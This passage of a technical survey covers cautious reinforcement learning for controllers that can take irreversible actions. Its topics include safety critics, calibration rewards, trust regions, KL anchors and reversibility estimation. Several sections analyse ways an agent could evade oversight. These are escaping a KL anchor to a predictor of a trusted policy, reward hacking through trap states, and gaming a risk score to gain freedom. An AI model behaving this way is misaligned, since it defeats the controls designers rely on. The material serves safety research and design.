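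In the last task, a driving game, obstacles appeared only beside the road during training, and hitting one carried a penalty of twice the car's speed. The researchers then put obstacles on the road. Agents that followed the average almost always drove at full speed, while the cautious ones drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles. Some of the candidate reward functions had generalised from roadside collisions to collisions on the road, and the cautious policies gave weight to those candidates.

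This caution depended on having enough training data. With 1 percent of the digit images, lowering k produced no caution, because the ensemble hadn't learned that the help action gives a small, steady reward. The method also needs an exact evaluation of each policy and assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the state. These requirements are much easier to meet in the driving game than in a real plant.

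### Adding caution where risk is high

Some controllers estimate safety separately from reward, using a safety critic, a model that predicts the safety violations an action will lead to. If violations are rare in the data, the critic may underestimate them. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) deliberately make the critic's estimates too high. This makes it less likely to miss a danger, but it can also give safe and dangerous actions similar estimates, which leaves the policy little to learn from.

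*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) describes the Uncertain Safety Critic, which adds most of the caution where the critic is unsure and the predicted cost is high. It measures uncertainty, u, by how sensitive the critic's parameters are to a particular record. The weight on the conservative part of the training objective is log(1 + u), doubled when the predicted cost is above the batch average. A low-cost action with u = 0.1 gets a weight of about 0.1, while a high-cost action with u = 3 gets about 2.8.

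A second step is meant to stop this caution from perpetuating itself. The software estimates the costs of the most uncertain records from nearby records where the critic's predictions are less uncertain. It then trains the critic on those estimates, with a limit on how far its predictions may move. This adds no new observations, so the estimates could hide a narrow hazard between two safe areas.

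Bethell and colleagues compared the method with a uniformly conservative critic in six simulated tasks. In the table, "CSC" is the conservative critic and "USC" is the Uncertain Safety Critic. Training figures are averages over five runs, and final costs are averages over ten runs of the finished policies.

| Task (cost budget) | Training reward: CSC | USC | Training cost: CSC | USC | Final cost: CSC | USC |
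|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 9 hazards (1) | 6.56 | 6.55 | 1.03 | 0.96 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Car, 20 hazards (5) | 8.65 | 8.84 | 5.28 | 5.05 | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| Buttons, easier (5) | 5.48 | 6.38 | 5.57 | 6.02 | 7.9 | 15.9 |
| Buttons, harder (5) | 6.45 | 7.69 | 6.49 | 6.32 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
| Robot arm (5) | −1.53 | 3.92 | 3.91 | 3.20 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Running with a speed limit (0.1) | 4.13 | 3.76 | 2.71 | 0.20 | 16.0 | 0.2 |

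The new critic had a lower training cost in five tasks and a higher reward in four, though many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The reported 40 percent reduction in violations is relative to an agent with no safety mechanism in the easier button task. In that task, the new critic's training cost was 8 percent higher than the conservative critic's, but its finished policy completed the task in all ten runs, while the conservative critic's did so in seven.

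The finished policies still exceeded their budgets in four of the six tasks, sometimes by a factor of three or four. The evidence therefore suggests that the method improves the balance between reward and cost, but not that it produces a controller that reliably stays within its limits. Bethell and colleagues also show that the critic's errors generally increase with its measured uncertainty, u. This is good evidence that u ranks predictions correctly by their likely error, but a designer would still need something like conformal prediction to estimate how large an error a given value of u implies.

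Other methods also vary caution from state to state. *UNIQ* does this with an ensemble and conformal prediction when a controller learns from stored data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses the standard deviation of a safety estimate to set how strongly it filters actions. All safety critics face a problem that Yang, Teh and colleagues call the safety paradox in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (2026). As a policy becomes safer, it produces fewer violations to learn from, so its estimate of where the dangers are gets worse.

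### Confidence that a language model states

An agent built on a language model can state its confidence as a number, but ordinary reinforcement learning makes this number unreliable. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and reporting doubt does not increase the reward.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty called the Brier score, the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. They call the method RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

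reward = y − (q − y)²

Suppose the model is right 60 percent of the time on a certain kind of question. If it states a confidence of 0.9, it scores 0.99 when right and −0.81 when wrong, for an average of 0.27. If it states 0.6, it scores 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.36. Stating the true probability always gives the highest average.

The model also gains nothing by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence in it. When its stated confidence q equals the true chance of being right, p, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. Under a logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score forecasts, a deliberately wrong answer can earn more than an honest attempt. An answer with a 60 percent chance of being right and an honest confidence earns an average of −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

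Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs to create uncertainty. They tested it on the same kind of question and on six other sets of questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so 0 is best.

| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error |
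|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Ordinary, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

MIT's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* reports that the error fell by up to 90 percent. That matches the result on the training task, but on the other tasks the error fell by about half, to 0.21. This is still large for a gate, since actions with a stated confidence of 90 percent might succeed only 70 percent of the time. Damani and colleagues also found that on unfamiliar tasks the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers could add up to more than 100 percent.

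A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 62 percent of the time and always states 62 percent has no calibration error, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. On the training task, RLCR gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 69 percent of the time, where 50 percent would be chance. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the model's confidence in its reasoning. Both methods need answers that somebody can mark right or wrong, and irreversible actions seldom provide many.

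### When every model makes the same mistake

Suppose the plant shutdown is really worth 80, but a faulty sensor has corrupted the data and all five models in an ensemble estimate its value at 110. The standard deviation of their estimates is zero, so the penalty is zero at any β and the controller chooses the shutdown over a baseline worth 100.

Each model's error has a part shared by all the models and a part of its own. Subtracting one model's estimate from another's cancels the shared part, so disagreement between models can only measure the parts that are their own. If the models differ slightly, with a standard deviation of 0.7, a β above 14.3 would stop the shutdown. But it would also cut the value of the harmless set-point change from 104 to about 61, and the controller would hardly ever act.

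*Learning to Be Cautious* gives a mild example. Its most cautious agent usually asked for help with letters, but not with ones such as "o", "s" and "z", which look like 0, 5 and 2. The candidates had all learned from the same digits and agreed on these letters. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* (2025) describes a similar problem in robots, where filters built on learned models can confidently classify an unfamiliar danger as safe. Its method adds a conformal threshold on the model's epistemic uncertainty, which helps only if that uncertainty rises when the danger appears.

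Conformal prediction can reveal a shared error if the calibration records include correctly measured results. An error of 30 with an uncertainty of 0.7 gives a score of 43, which would raise the multiplier sharply if such errors were common. Irreversible actions often have no results to compare because nobody has tried them, so a gate for them should not depend on the uncertainty estimate alone. Training the models on different data or sensors makes shared errors less likely, and a physics-based model may fail in different ways from a neural network.

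### A calibration test

A builder can test an uncertainty estimate with past decisions whose results are known:

1. Hold back the most recent period, such as the last season, instead of a random sample. A random sample would hide the effect of changing conditions.
2. Count how often the result falls inside the interval. With 100 cases and a 90 percent target, chance alone will usually produce between 84 and 96.
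3. Repeat the count for each type of action, for each season and for the cases with the highest measured uncertainty. Use the worst group to judge the estimate.
4. Repeat it for only those actions that the controller ranked highest. Overestimates collect there, so coverage can be poor even when the overall figure is good.
5. For stated confidence, group similar values and compare each group's average with its success rate. Suppose 60 actions have an average confidence of 0.9 and 48 succeed, while 40 have an average of 0.6 and 26 succeed. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.
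6. Sort the cases by uncertainty and discard the most uncertain ones in stages. The average error of the remaining cases should fall. If it doesn't, no choice of β will direct the caution to the right actions.
7. Test for shared errors by creating one. Remove all the hot days from the training data, or add a constant error to one sensor, then retrain every model and see whether the measured uncertainty rises in the affected cases.
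8. Run the test again after each policy update, because the new policy will reach states that the old records don't represent.

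## Limiting how far each policy update can go

A policy that changes only a little at a time stays closer to the states covered by the controller's records. Designers can limit the change with a trust region, which restricts how far each update can move the policy. They can also use an anchor, which penalises distance from a fixed baseline throughout training.

### Mixing in a fraction of the new policy

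Kakade and Langford introduced conservative policy iteration in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). The learner works out a candidate policy that looks better than the old one, but follows it in only a fraction α of its decisions:

new policy = (1 − α) × old policy + α × candidate

The method relies on advantages, where an action's advantage is how much more it is worth than the old policy's average choice in the same state. The gain from a new policy depends on its advantages in the states that the new policy visits. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) starts from this identity. The learner only has data from the states that the old policy visited. Using those states instead causes an error that grows with α², because the error requires the candidate to have acted earlier, leading to an unfamiliar state, and to act again there.

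Schulman and colleagues gave the resulting bound in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015). Let A be the candidate's expected advantage over the states in the data, M the largest size of its expected advantage in any one state, and γ the discount factor. Then

improvement ≥ αA / (1 − γ) − 2γMα² / (1 − γ)²

The right-hand side is largest when α = A(1 − γ) / (4γM). With A = 0.1, M = 1 and γ = 0.9, α is 0.01 / 3.6, or about 0.003, and the guaranteed improvement is 0.0014. At twice that α, the guaranteed improvement is zero, and at an α of 0.1 the bound allows a loss of 1.7.

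Such a small step is of little practical use. If the cooling plant's controller makes a decision every five minutes, the candidate would make fewer than one of the 288 decisions each day. The gain would also be too small to confirm by measurement. If daily returns have a standard deviation of 1, reducing the standard error of their average to 0.0014 would take about 520,000 days of data, or 1,400 years.

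The bound is this strict because it covers the worst case, in which the candidate policy's departures from the current policy lead to the states where it does the most harm. Steps larger than the bound allows usually work well, so later methods still limit each step but choose the limit by experiment.

### TRPO and PPO

Schulman and colleagues extended the bound from mixtures to any new policy, and called their algorithm TRPO. They measured the distance between two policies by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when both give every action the same probability and grows as the probabilities move apart:

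KL(old ‖ new) = Σ old(a) × ln [ old(a) / new(a) ]

The penalty in this version of the bound is 4γM/(1 − γ)² times the largest divergence in any state, where M is now the largest advantage of any single action. With the numbers above, the multiplier is 360, so a divergence of 0.01 gives a penalty of 3.6. A divergence that small would let a policy that chose equally often between two actions move only to about 57 and 43 percent.

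TRPO therefore drops the penalty and sets a fixed limit, often 0.01, on the average divergence over the states in the data. The algorithm runs the current policy, estimates the advantages, and finds the direction that raises expected advantage most for a given divergence. It moves as far in that direction as the limit allows, then checks the actual divergence and shortens the step if necessary. Learning becomes much faster, but the guarantee no longer applies. The average can also hide a large change in a rare state, where the policy may be able to take an irreversible action.

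Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, uses a simpler rule for each recorded action. Let r be the action's new probability divided by its old one. With the usual setting of 0.2, PPO maximises the average of

min [ r × advantage, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × advantage ]

where "clip" replaces any r outside the range with the nearest end of it. Suppose the old policy took an action 10 percent of the time and the action has a positive advantage. Raising its probability to 12 percent improves the objective, but going further adds nothing. If the advantage is negative, there is no benefit in going below 8 percent.

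Clipping removes the incentive to move the policy past the limit, but it doesn't stop the policy from doing so. Because the actions share one neural network, an update meant for one action can push another past its limit. Momentum, which carries part of an optimiser's earlier updates into the next one, can do the same. Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, cite an analysis by Fontana and colleagues in which momentum can keep moving the policy after clipping has suppressed the current signal. A designer who relies on PPO for caution should therefore also measure the divergence after each update.

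Trust regions are also used with newer kinds of policy. In *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching*, Thilges, Celik and colleagues (2026) add a trust-region term to stabilize the training of diffusion policies, which generate actions using the same technique as many image generators.

### Why an anchor is different

A trust region limits how much a policy can change in each update, but not how much it can change over many updates. Suppose a controller shuts down part of the plant in 0.1 percent of its decisions, and a faulty reward makes shutdowns look good. If each PPO update raises that probability by the permitted 20 percent, it passes 50 percent after 35 updates, even though every update was within the limit. The slow pace gives people time to notice the trend, but only if they are watching for it.

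An anchor measures distance from the same baseline at every stage of training, so small steps cannot add up unnoticed. The controller maximises

expected value − λ × KL(new policy ‖ baseline)

Here λ is a humility parameter, and a larger λ keeps the policy closer to the baseline. Many systems use both methods. For example, Wang and colleagues analyse an objective that penalises leaving a fixed reference policy, together with an update rule that also controls the divergence between consecutive policies.

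The best policy under an anchor has a simple form. Let b(a) be the baseline's probability for action a, p(a) the new policy's probability and Q(a) the value estimate. The objective is

Σ p(a) × { Q(a) − λ ln [ p(a) / b(a) ] }

Since Q(a) equals λ ln exp(Q(a)/λ), this is the same as

−λ Σ p(a) × ln { p(a) / [ b(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) ] }

Now let Z be the sum of b(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) over all actions, and let

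p\*(a) = b(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z

The objective becomes λ ln Z − λ KL(p ‖ p\*). The first term does not depend on the new policy, and the divergence is never negative, so the best choice is p = p\*. This anchored optimum is the baseline policy with each probability multiplied by exp(value/λ) and the results rescaled to add up to 1. Wang and colleagues give the same formula for a language model whose answers earn a reward of 1 or 0.

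Suppose the baseline takes an action with probability 0.001, and its estimated value is 10 units higher than that of every alternative.

| λ | Probability under the anchored optimum |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 1 | 96% |

Reducing λ from 5 to 1 turns a rare action into the usual one, so a designer has to set λ precisely. The effect of λ also depends on the scale of the values, so if the designer redefines the reward in a way that doubles every value, λ has to double to keep the same result.

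If the baseline's probability is exactly zero, the new policy never takes the action, whatever its estimated value. Otherwise, the exponent includes any error in the estimate. The shutdown from the earlier examples has an estimated value 10 units above the baseline's, with an uncertainty of 12. Using the pessimistic value with β = 0.5 would reduce this lead from 10 to 4, and at λ = 1 the probability of a shutdown would fall from 96 to 5 percent. The anchor and the pessimistic value therefore work well together, because only the pessimistic value responds to how uncertain each estimate is.

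### When the anchor is a prediction of a trusted policy

Often the designer has only a model trained to imitate the trusted policy, such as a language model that predicts human text. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that anchoring to such a model can fail to control a capable agent.

A good predictor has no record of how the trusted person behaves in an unfamiliar situation, so it has to spread its probability over many possibilities, including simple behaviours that the person would never choose. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.001 to the hypothesis that the person would now follow some simple harmful rule. An agent that follows this rule incurs a penalty of at most λ × ln 1,000, or about 6.9λ.

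The 6.9λ penalty is the total for the whole sequence of actions, however long it lasts. Once the agent has followed the rule for a few steps, those steps count as evidence about the person, and the predictor assigns a high probability to more of the same, so further steps add almost nothing to the penalty. If the anchor were the real person's policy, with a separate probability of 0.001 for each harmful step, the penalty for 100 steps would be 690λ. With the predictor, 100 steps that each earn one extra unit of reward add 100 units, while the total penalty is still 6.9λ. The agent may also have an incentive to create unfamiliar situations, because the penalty for harmful behaviour is smaller there.

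Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this result for an idealised predictor. They also trained a language model with such a penalty and found evidence that the problem is plausible in practice, though they acknowledge that the systems of the time were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the mechanism than for how often it would cause harm.

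This argument has partial replies. It does not apply in the same way to a baseline whose probabilities the designer knows exactly, such as an older controller that never shuts down the plant. Short episodes also help if the predictor is reset between them, because the agent then incurs the penalty again in each one. A larger λ makes the harmful rule less attractive, but it also suppresses useful actions to which the predictor assigns equally low probability. Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do", which relies on asking for help when the trusted person's choice is uncertain.

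### Learning from a fixed set of records

In offline learning, a controller learns only from stored data. It cannot try an action it has overrated and correct the estimate from the result, so overestimates can build up from one update to the next. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by lowering the estimated values of actions that the new policy favours and raising those of actions that are common in the data.

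In a simple version with a separate value for every state and action, the adjustment is

new value = ordinary target − c × [ (new policy's probability / data probability) − 1 ]

where c sets the amount of caution. Suppose the plant's operators made no change in 80 percent of the records, changed a set-point in 18 percent, and shut down part of the plant in 2 percent. The candidate policy would do these 10, 40 and 50 percent of the time. With c = 0.5:

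| Action | Ordinary target | Probability ratio | Conservative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 0.125 | 100.4 |
| Set-point change | 104 | 2.2 | 103.4 |
| Shutdown | 110 | 25 | 98 |

The set-point change now looks best, but this ratio does not measure uncertainty. It would be 25 whether the data contained 20 shutdowns or 20,000, although 20,000 would allow a much more accurate estimate.

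Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) use the number of records directly in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*. Where an action has fewer records than a chosen threshold, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for it. The learner may change only the probabilities of the other actions. With a threshold of 50, the 20 shutdowns in the plant's 1,000 records are too few. The new policy therefore keeps shutting down part of the plant 2 percent of the time, as the operators did, and makes the set-point change the remaining 98 percent of the time.

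The threshold is a humility parameter, and raising it leaves more decisions to the baseline. The method is only as safe as those decisions. When measurements are continuous, no state recurs exactly, so the method also needs a way to count similar states.

### A test before the new policy goes live

A designer can let the learner change the policy freely and limit which policies are deployed. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proposes a test for this. The learner uses one part of the data to find a candidate policy and the other part to estimate its performance. The candidate replaces the old policy only if a lower confidence bound on its performance exceeds a required level, such as the baseline's performance.

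The held-out records come from the old policy, so the test follows Prinster and colleagues in giving more weight to days whose actions the new policy is more likely than the old one to take. Suppose the baseline is worth 100, the candidate's reweighted average is 103, and the reweighted daily results have a standard deviation of 30. With 400 days of data, the standard error is 1.5 and the one-sided 95 percent lower bound is 103 − 1.645 × 1.5, or 100.5, which is above the baseline, so the candidate passes. With 100 days, the same estimate has a lower bound of 98.1, so the candidate fails.

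Small policy updates are less likely to go wrong and are also easier to evaluate, because large changes make the test much less informative. If the plant makes 24 decisions in a day and the new policy is twice as likely to take each recorded action, that day's weight is 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, and that one day can determine the whole average. If no probability rises by more than 20 percent, the largest possible weight is about 80.

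Testing more candidate policies weakens the evidence from a pass, because it raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. If 20 candidates are no better than the baseline and each has an independent 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. The designer can divide the permitted 5 percent error rate among the 20 candidates, testing each at 0.25 percent, or collect fresh data for the final test.

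An average also gives little information about rare disasters. If the new policy would cause a serious failure on one day in 1,000, a sample of 400 representative days has a 67 percent chance of including none. If the old policy never took the action that causes the failure, reweighting its data cannot reveal the failure. Such actions need a separate check each time the controller proposes one.

### Updates that assume the current policy is worse than it looks

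The limits in TRPO and PPO are the same size whether the controller has much data or little. SHAPO, the method of Mani and colleagues, makes the direction of each update depend on uncertainty about the policy's own parameters, the numbers in its neural network. Each update has four steps:

1. Calculate the direction in which a small change to the parameters would most improve performance.
2. Move the other way, to the worst policy within a small KL divergence of the present one.
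3. Calculate the best direction of improvement from that worse policy.
4. Return to the original policy and move it in this new direction, within an ordinary trust region.

The size of the backward step is the humility parameter. Mani and colleagues show that, under a normal approximation, this size corresponds to a chosen level of pessimism. With n independent observations, a step of z²/(2n) leads to the most likely policy whose performance is z standard deviations below the estimate. For the worst 5 percent of cases, z is 1.645, so the step is 0.0014 with 1,000 observations and 0.00014 with 10,000.

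In practice nobody knows n, because consecutive measurements from a controller resemble one another. Mani and colleagues therefore choose a constant step by trial. If n is the number of observations so far, a constant step of 0.005 corresponds to the worst 16 percent of cases after 100 observations and the worst 0.1 percent after 1,000, so the method oddly becomes more pessimistic as it collects more data. The team also tested a step that shrinks as n grows, and both versions did better than the original algorithm.

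The method moves the policy away from rare actions that go badly faster than an ordinary update would, and toward rare actions that go well more slowly. In a simplified example with a single state, the policy draws its actions from a normal distribution and the backward step is 0.005. For an action three standard deviations from the average, the response to a bad result is 30 percent stronger than in an ordinary update, and the response to a good result is 24 percent weaker. At one standard deviation, both responses change by only about 1 percent.

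Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to several existing safe-learning algorithms and tested them on two simulated navigation tasks and two running tasks, with five training runs each. SHAPO improved safety, reward or both across the tasks. It also reduced the worst outcomes, which matters more here than a better average. For a four-legged runner, episode costs fell even at the 95th percentile, but for a two-legged walker they fell only at the 80th, and the 95th percentile stayed near one fall per episode.

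The researchers tuned SHAPO's settings but left those of the original algorithms unchanged, which may have given it some advantage. However, SHAPO helped at every starting value they tried for one algorithm's safety penalty. Applying a similar technique only to the value estimates did not make exploration safer, so the benefit seems to come from changing the policy update.

### Remembering where harm occurred

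A controller that tries to keep a cost low tends to underestimate the costs of the actions it prefers, which is the optimizer's curse in reverse. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared estimated costs with averages over 1,000 simulated episodes and found that two standard algorithms consistently underestimated them.

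MICE stores the unsafe states that the previous policy reached. It then adds an extra cost to any new state that resembles them, based on the ten nearest states in memory. Each of the ten contributes 1 if it is identical to the new state, 0.09 at a distance of 0.1, and 0.001 at a distance of 1. The software takes the square root of the sum and rescales it to get the extra cost. A multiplier raises the extra cost when the controller has been underestimating costs and lowers it when the controller has been overestimating them. A trust region keeps the new policy close to the one that collected the memories, so that the memories remain relevant.

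Gao and colleagues prove a limit on how far one update can exceed the permitted cost, but the limit is loose. With a trust region of 0.01, a largest expected cost advantage of 1 and γ = 0.9, it allows an excess of 12.7 minus the total extra cost that MICE adds. With γ = 0.99, the 12.7 rises to 1,400, while the permitted cost in the experiments was 25. The evidence for MICE is therefore mainly experimental.

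The researchers tested MICE on eight simulated tasks, with six training runs each. It reduced violations while earning rewards similar to or better than the other methods, and in four running tasks with a speed limit it stayed within the permitted cost throughout training. Adding caution in particular states worked better than adding it everywhere. When the researchers replaced the memory with a fixed extra cost of 3, 5 or 15 in every state, rewards fell, and a fixed cost of 5 led to more violations than a fixed cost of 3.

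MICE responds to similarity with past harm, not to uncertainty. A state unlike anything in its memory gets almost no extra cost, even if the controller knows nothing about it. MICE also can't help until its memory contains unsafe states, so it can't prevent the first irreversible accident by itself. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing records where unsafe experience is too expensive to collect. Keeping those records permanently would also help once the policy becomes safe, because a memory of only recent violations would then empty.

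### Discounting a doubtful reward

The methods so far assume that the reward measures what the designer wants. If it doesn't, small updates only slow the controller's progress towards the wrong goal. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes reducing the score of an action when value estimates disagree or when people disagree about its reward:

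score = average value estimate / [ 1 + λ × (weighted sum of the two disagreements) ]

In this method, UARD, λ sets the strength of the discount. Singha uses λ = 2 and a weight of 0.5 for each kind of disagreement.

Dividing by uncertainty has the drawback, which subtracting it does not, that the controller's choice depends on where the value scale has its zero. In the cooling plant, with no disagreement between people, the scores are 100 for the baseline, 26 for the set-point change and 8.5 for the shutdown, so the controller does nothing. If the designer measures the same values relative to the baseline, as 0, 4 and 10, the scores are 0, 1 and 0.8, and the controller changes the set-point. Negative values cause a worse problem, because the formula then favours uncertain actions. An action worth −10 scores −10 if its value is certain and −2 if the estimates disagree by 4. Singha's proofs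 that the score behaves sensibly assume that values are not negative.

The main experiment used a simulated grid in which certain squares, the traps, paid a reward of 4 although the designer did not want the agent to enter them. The true goal paid 10. On the largest grid, the agents made the following numbers of trap visits in their last 100 episodes:

| Method | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deep Q-learning | 4,290 |
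| Conservative Q-learning | 4,367 |
| TRPO | 4,359 |
| UARD | 274 |

Singha reports this as a 93.6 percent reduction. The TRPO and conservative Q-learning results are consistent with the idea that limiting updates does not correct a faulty reward.

The evidence for UARD itself is weak. The human feedback came from three simulated annotators, and Singha made one of them especially inconsistent at the traps, which gave the method a signal of where the traps were. In a smaller grid, using only the disagreement between value estimates reduced trap visits from 16 to 4. This is better evidence because it does not depend on the annotators.

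An agent can also avoid traps without completing the task. On the largest grid, UARD's observed reward averaged 1.2 per episode, all of which could have come from the remaining trap visits, so the agent seems to have rarely reached the goal. On the smallest grid, its true return was −4.0, better than the ordinary agent's −19.8 but still negative. Singha gives the gap between observed and true returns there as 3.2, but the paper's figures of 9.1 observed and −4.0 true imply a gap of 13.1.

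### Loosening the limit when the baseline is dangerous

All these limits treat staying close to an earlier policy as the cautious choice. Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Frictive Policy Optimization for LLMs*, propose the opposite for situations in which the earlier policy is itself the danger. Their "friction-conditioned trust region" sets the limit separately for each dialogue history h:

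KL(new policy ‖ base policy) ≤ ε₀ + κ × Risk(h)

Here ε₀ is the ordinary limit, κ is a multiplier, and Risk(h) estimates how dangerous the base policy would be in that situation. Despite the name, this works as an anchor because it measures distance from a fixed base policy.

Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy give the example of a person and an agent building with blocks. The person asks the agent to put the red block on the tall stack next to the blue one, but there are two tall stacks and two blue blocks. The base policy has learned to follow instructions immediately, so it tends to guess. Suppose it asks for clarification 5 percent of the time. With a limit of 0.05, the new policy could ask at most about 13 percent of the time. If a high risk score raises the limit to 1.15, the new policy could ask up to about 60 percent of the time. When the instruction is clear, the limit stays low and the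 agent follows the instruction.

The reversal makes sense because uncertainty about a new policy and distrust of the old one require different responses. A controller with unreliable new value estimates should stay close to a baseline that works, but if the baseline is likely to cause harm, staying close to it preserves that harm. Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy make this distinction and accept that a tighter limit is right when the risk comes from unstable learning.

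Both conditions often hold at once. A heat wave, for example, may be outside both the old controller's range and the new policy's data, and the formula would then give the new policy the most freedom where its estimates are worst. A higher limit also permits change in any direction. Depending only on the reward, the agent could learn to ask more questions or to take a harmful action that the base policy would have avoided.

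The risk score is another weak point. Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy warn that a policy could learn to exploit friction, the broader score of good and bad interventions that their framework depends on, without reducing the real risk. Because a dialogue's score depends on what has happened so far, an agent might also steer the conversation towards situations that give it more freedom. They report no experiments, so nobody yet knows how serious these problems would be.

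A designer could reduce the danger by loosening the limit only for responses such as asking a question, refusing, or calling an engineer. During a heat wave, the plant's controller could then depart from the old policy to request help, while the limit on shutdowns stayed unchanged. If the situation needs a different physical action, switching to another tested baseline policy is safer than removing the limit.

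## Deciding which actions cannot be undone

Someone has to decide which actions are irreversible before a designer can put a tighter limit or a gate on them. The same action can be reversible in one building and irreversible in another with identical equipment, because reversibility depends on who would restore the earlier state, what they would need, and how quickly they could do it.

### Reversibility as a matter of degree

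Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define reversibility as a probability. If the controller takes action a in state s, then

degree of reversibility within K steps = the highest probability, under any policy, of returning to s within K steps

With no limit on the number of steps, a degree of 1 means the action is reversible and 0 means it is irreversible.

Suppose the cooling plant's controller can reverse a set-point change within an hour 99 percent of the time, but cannot restart equipment that it has shut down. The shutdown then has a degree of reversibility of 0 for the controller at any deadline. An engineer with the right spare parts might restart the equipment by the next morning 95 percent of the time. The degree for the engineer is 0.95 with a deadline of a day, but 0 with a deadline of an hour, which is the relevant deadline in a heat wave.

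The designer also has to define what counts as the same state. The weather and the exact temperatures never repeat, so a very strict definition would make every action irreversible, while a loose one could ignore damage such as wear on a restarted compressor.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for exact restoration in software. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the change. A complete log is not enough if the agent lacks permission to reverse the change or a customer has already seen it.

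Compensating for a change is different from restoring the earlier state. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) gives the examples of sending a correction after a mistaken email and cancelling a ticket for a fee. The recipient has still read the first email, and the fee is still spent. An "undo" button can hide this difference. Before users confirm a rollback, the interface in *Task-State Governance* (2026) therefore shows them which effects it cannot compensate for automatically.

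### Estimating reversibility from the order of events

A dropped glass goes from the table to the floor and never returns, while a rubber ball bounces back up. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, uses this comparison to explain how a program can learn reversibility without anyone labelling the data. If two events always occur in the same order, the change between them is probably irreversible. The method of Grinsztajn and colleagues works as follows:

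1. Record the controller's experience and pick pairs of observations that are close together in time.
2. Shuffle each pair and train a neural network to predict which observation came first.
3. Apply the network to the observations before and after an action. If it is confident enough about their order, treat the action as irreversible.
4. Either subtract a penalty from the reward for such actions, or reject them and draw another action from the policy until one passes.

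The researchers prove that the resulting score is at least half the degree of reversibility under the policy that produced the data. A score of 0.1 therefore means that this policy returns to the earlier state at most 20 percent of the time, though another policy might return more often. If the data-producing policy takes every available action at least 2.5 percent of the time, a score below 0.0003 means that no policy can always undo the action in two steps. For an undo that takes 17 steps, the threshold is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸, far too small to be useful.

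In a pole-balancing task, the researchers trained the network on random attempts that lasted 20 steps on average. With a suitable threshold, a policy that chose actions at random but rejected irreversible ones kept the pole up for the maximum of 50,000 steps. Two standard learning algorithms kept it up for at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. In another task, walking on grass spoiled it. An agent with the same filter learned to reach its goal without ever stepping on the grass, although it learned more slowly.

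The penalty suits tasks that need some irreversible actions. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, only about 1 percent of actions are irreversible, but Ferret estimates that about half the levels require at least one. An agent with the penalty solved virtually all of 1,000 levels, while a perfect filter, which blocks every irreversible action, would have made about half of them impossible.

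The method can wrongly classify an action as irreversible because the controller always takes actions in the same order. If a controller always inspects pump A before pump B, the training data contain only that order, although nothing prevents the reverse. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this risk by using policies that keep changing and include some randomness. A more serious problem for a gate is that neither the network nor the uncertainty estimates are based on any data about a shutdown that nobody has tried.

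### Learning to recognise a dead end

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, studied robots that learn on their own for long periods and can get stuck, for instance by pushing an object off a table. They call a state irreversible if the robot cannot recover by itself, even though a person can reset the scene. Their method, PAINT, repeats four steps:

1. The robot acts and learns until a classifier estimates the probability that its current state is reversible at less than 0.5.
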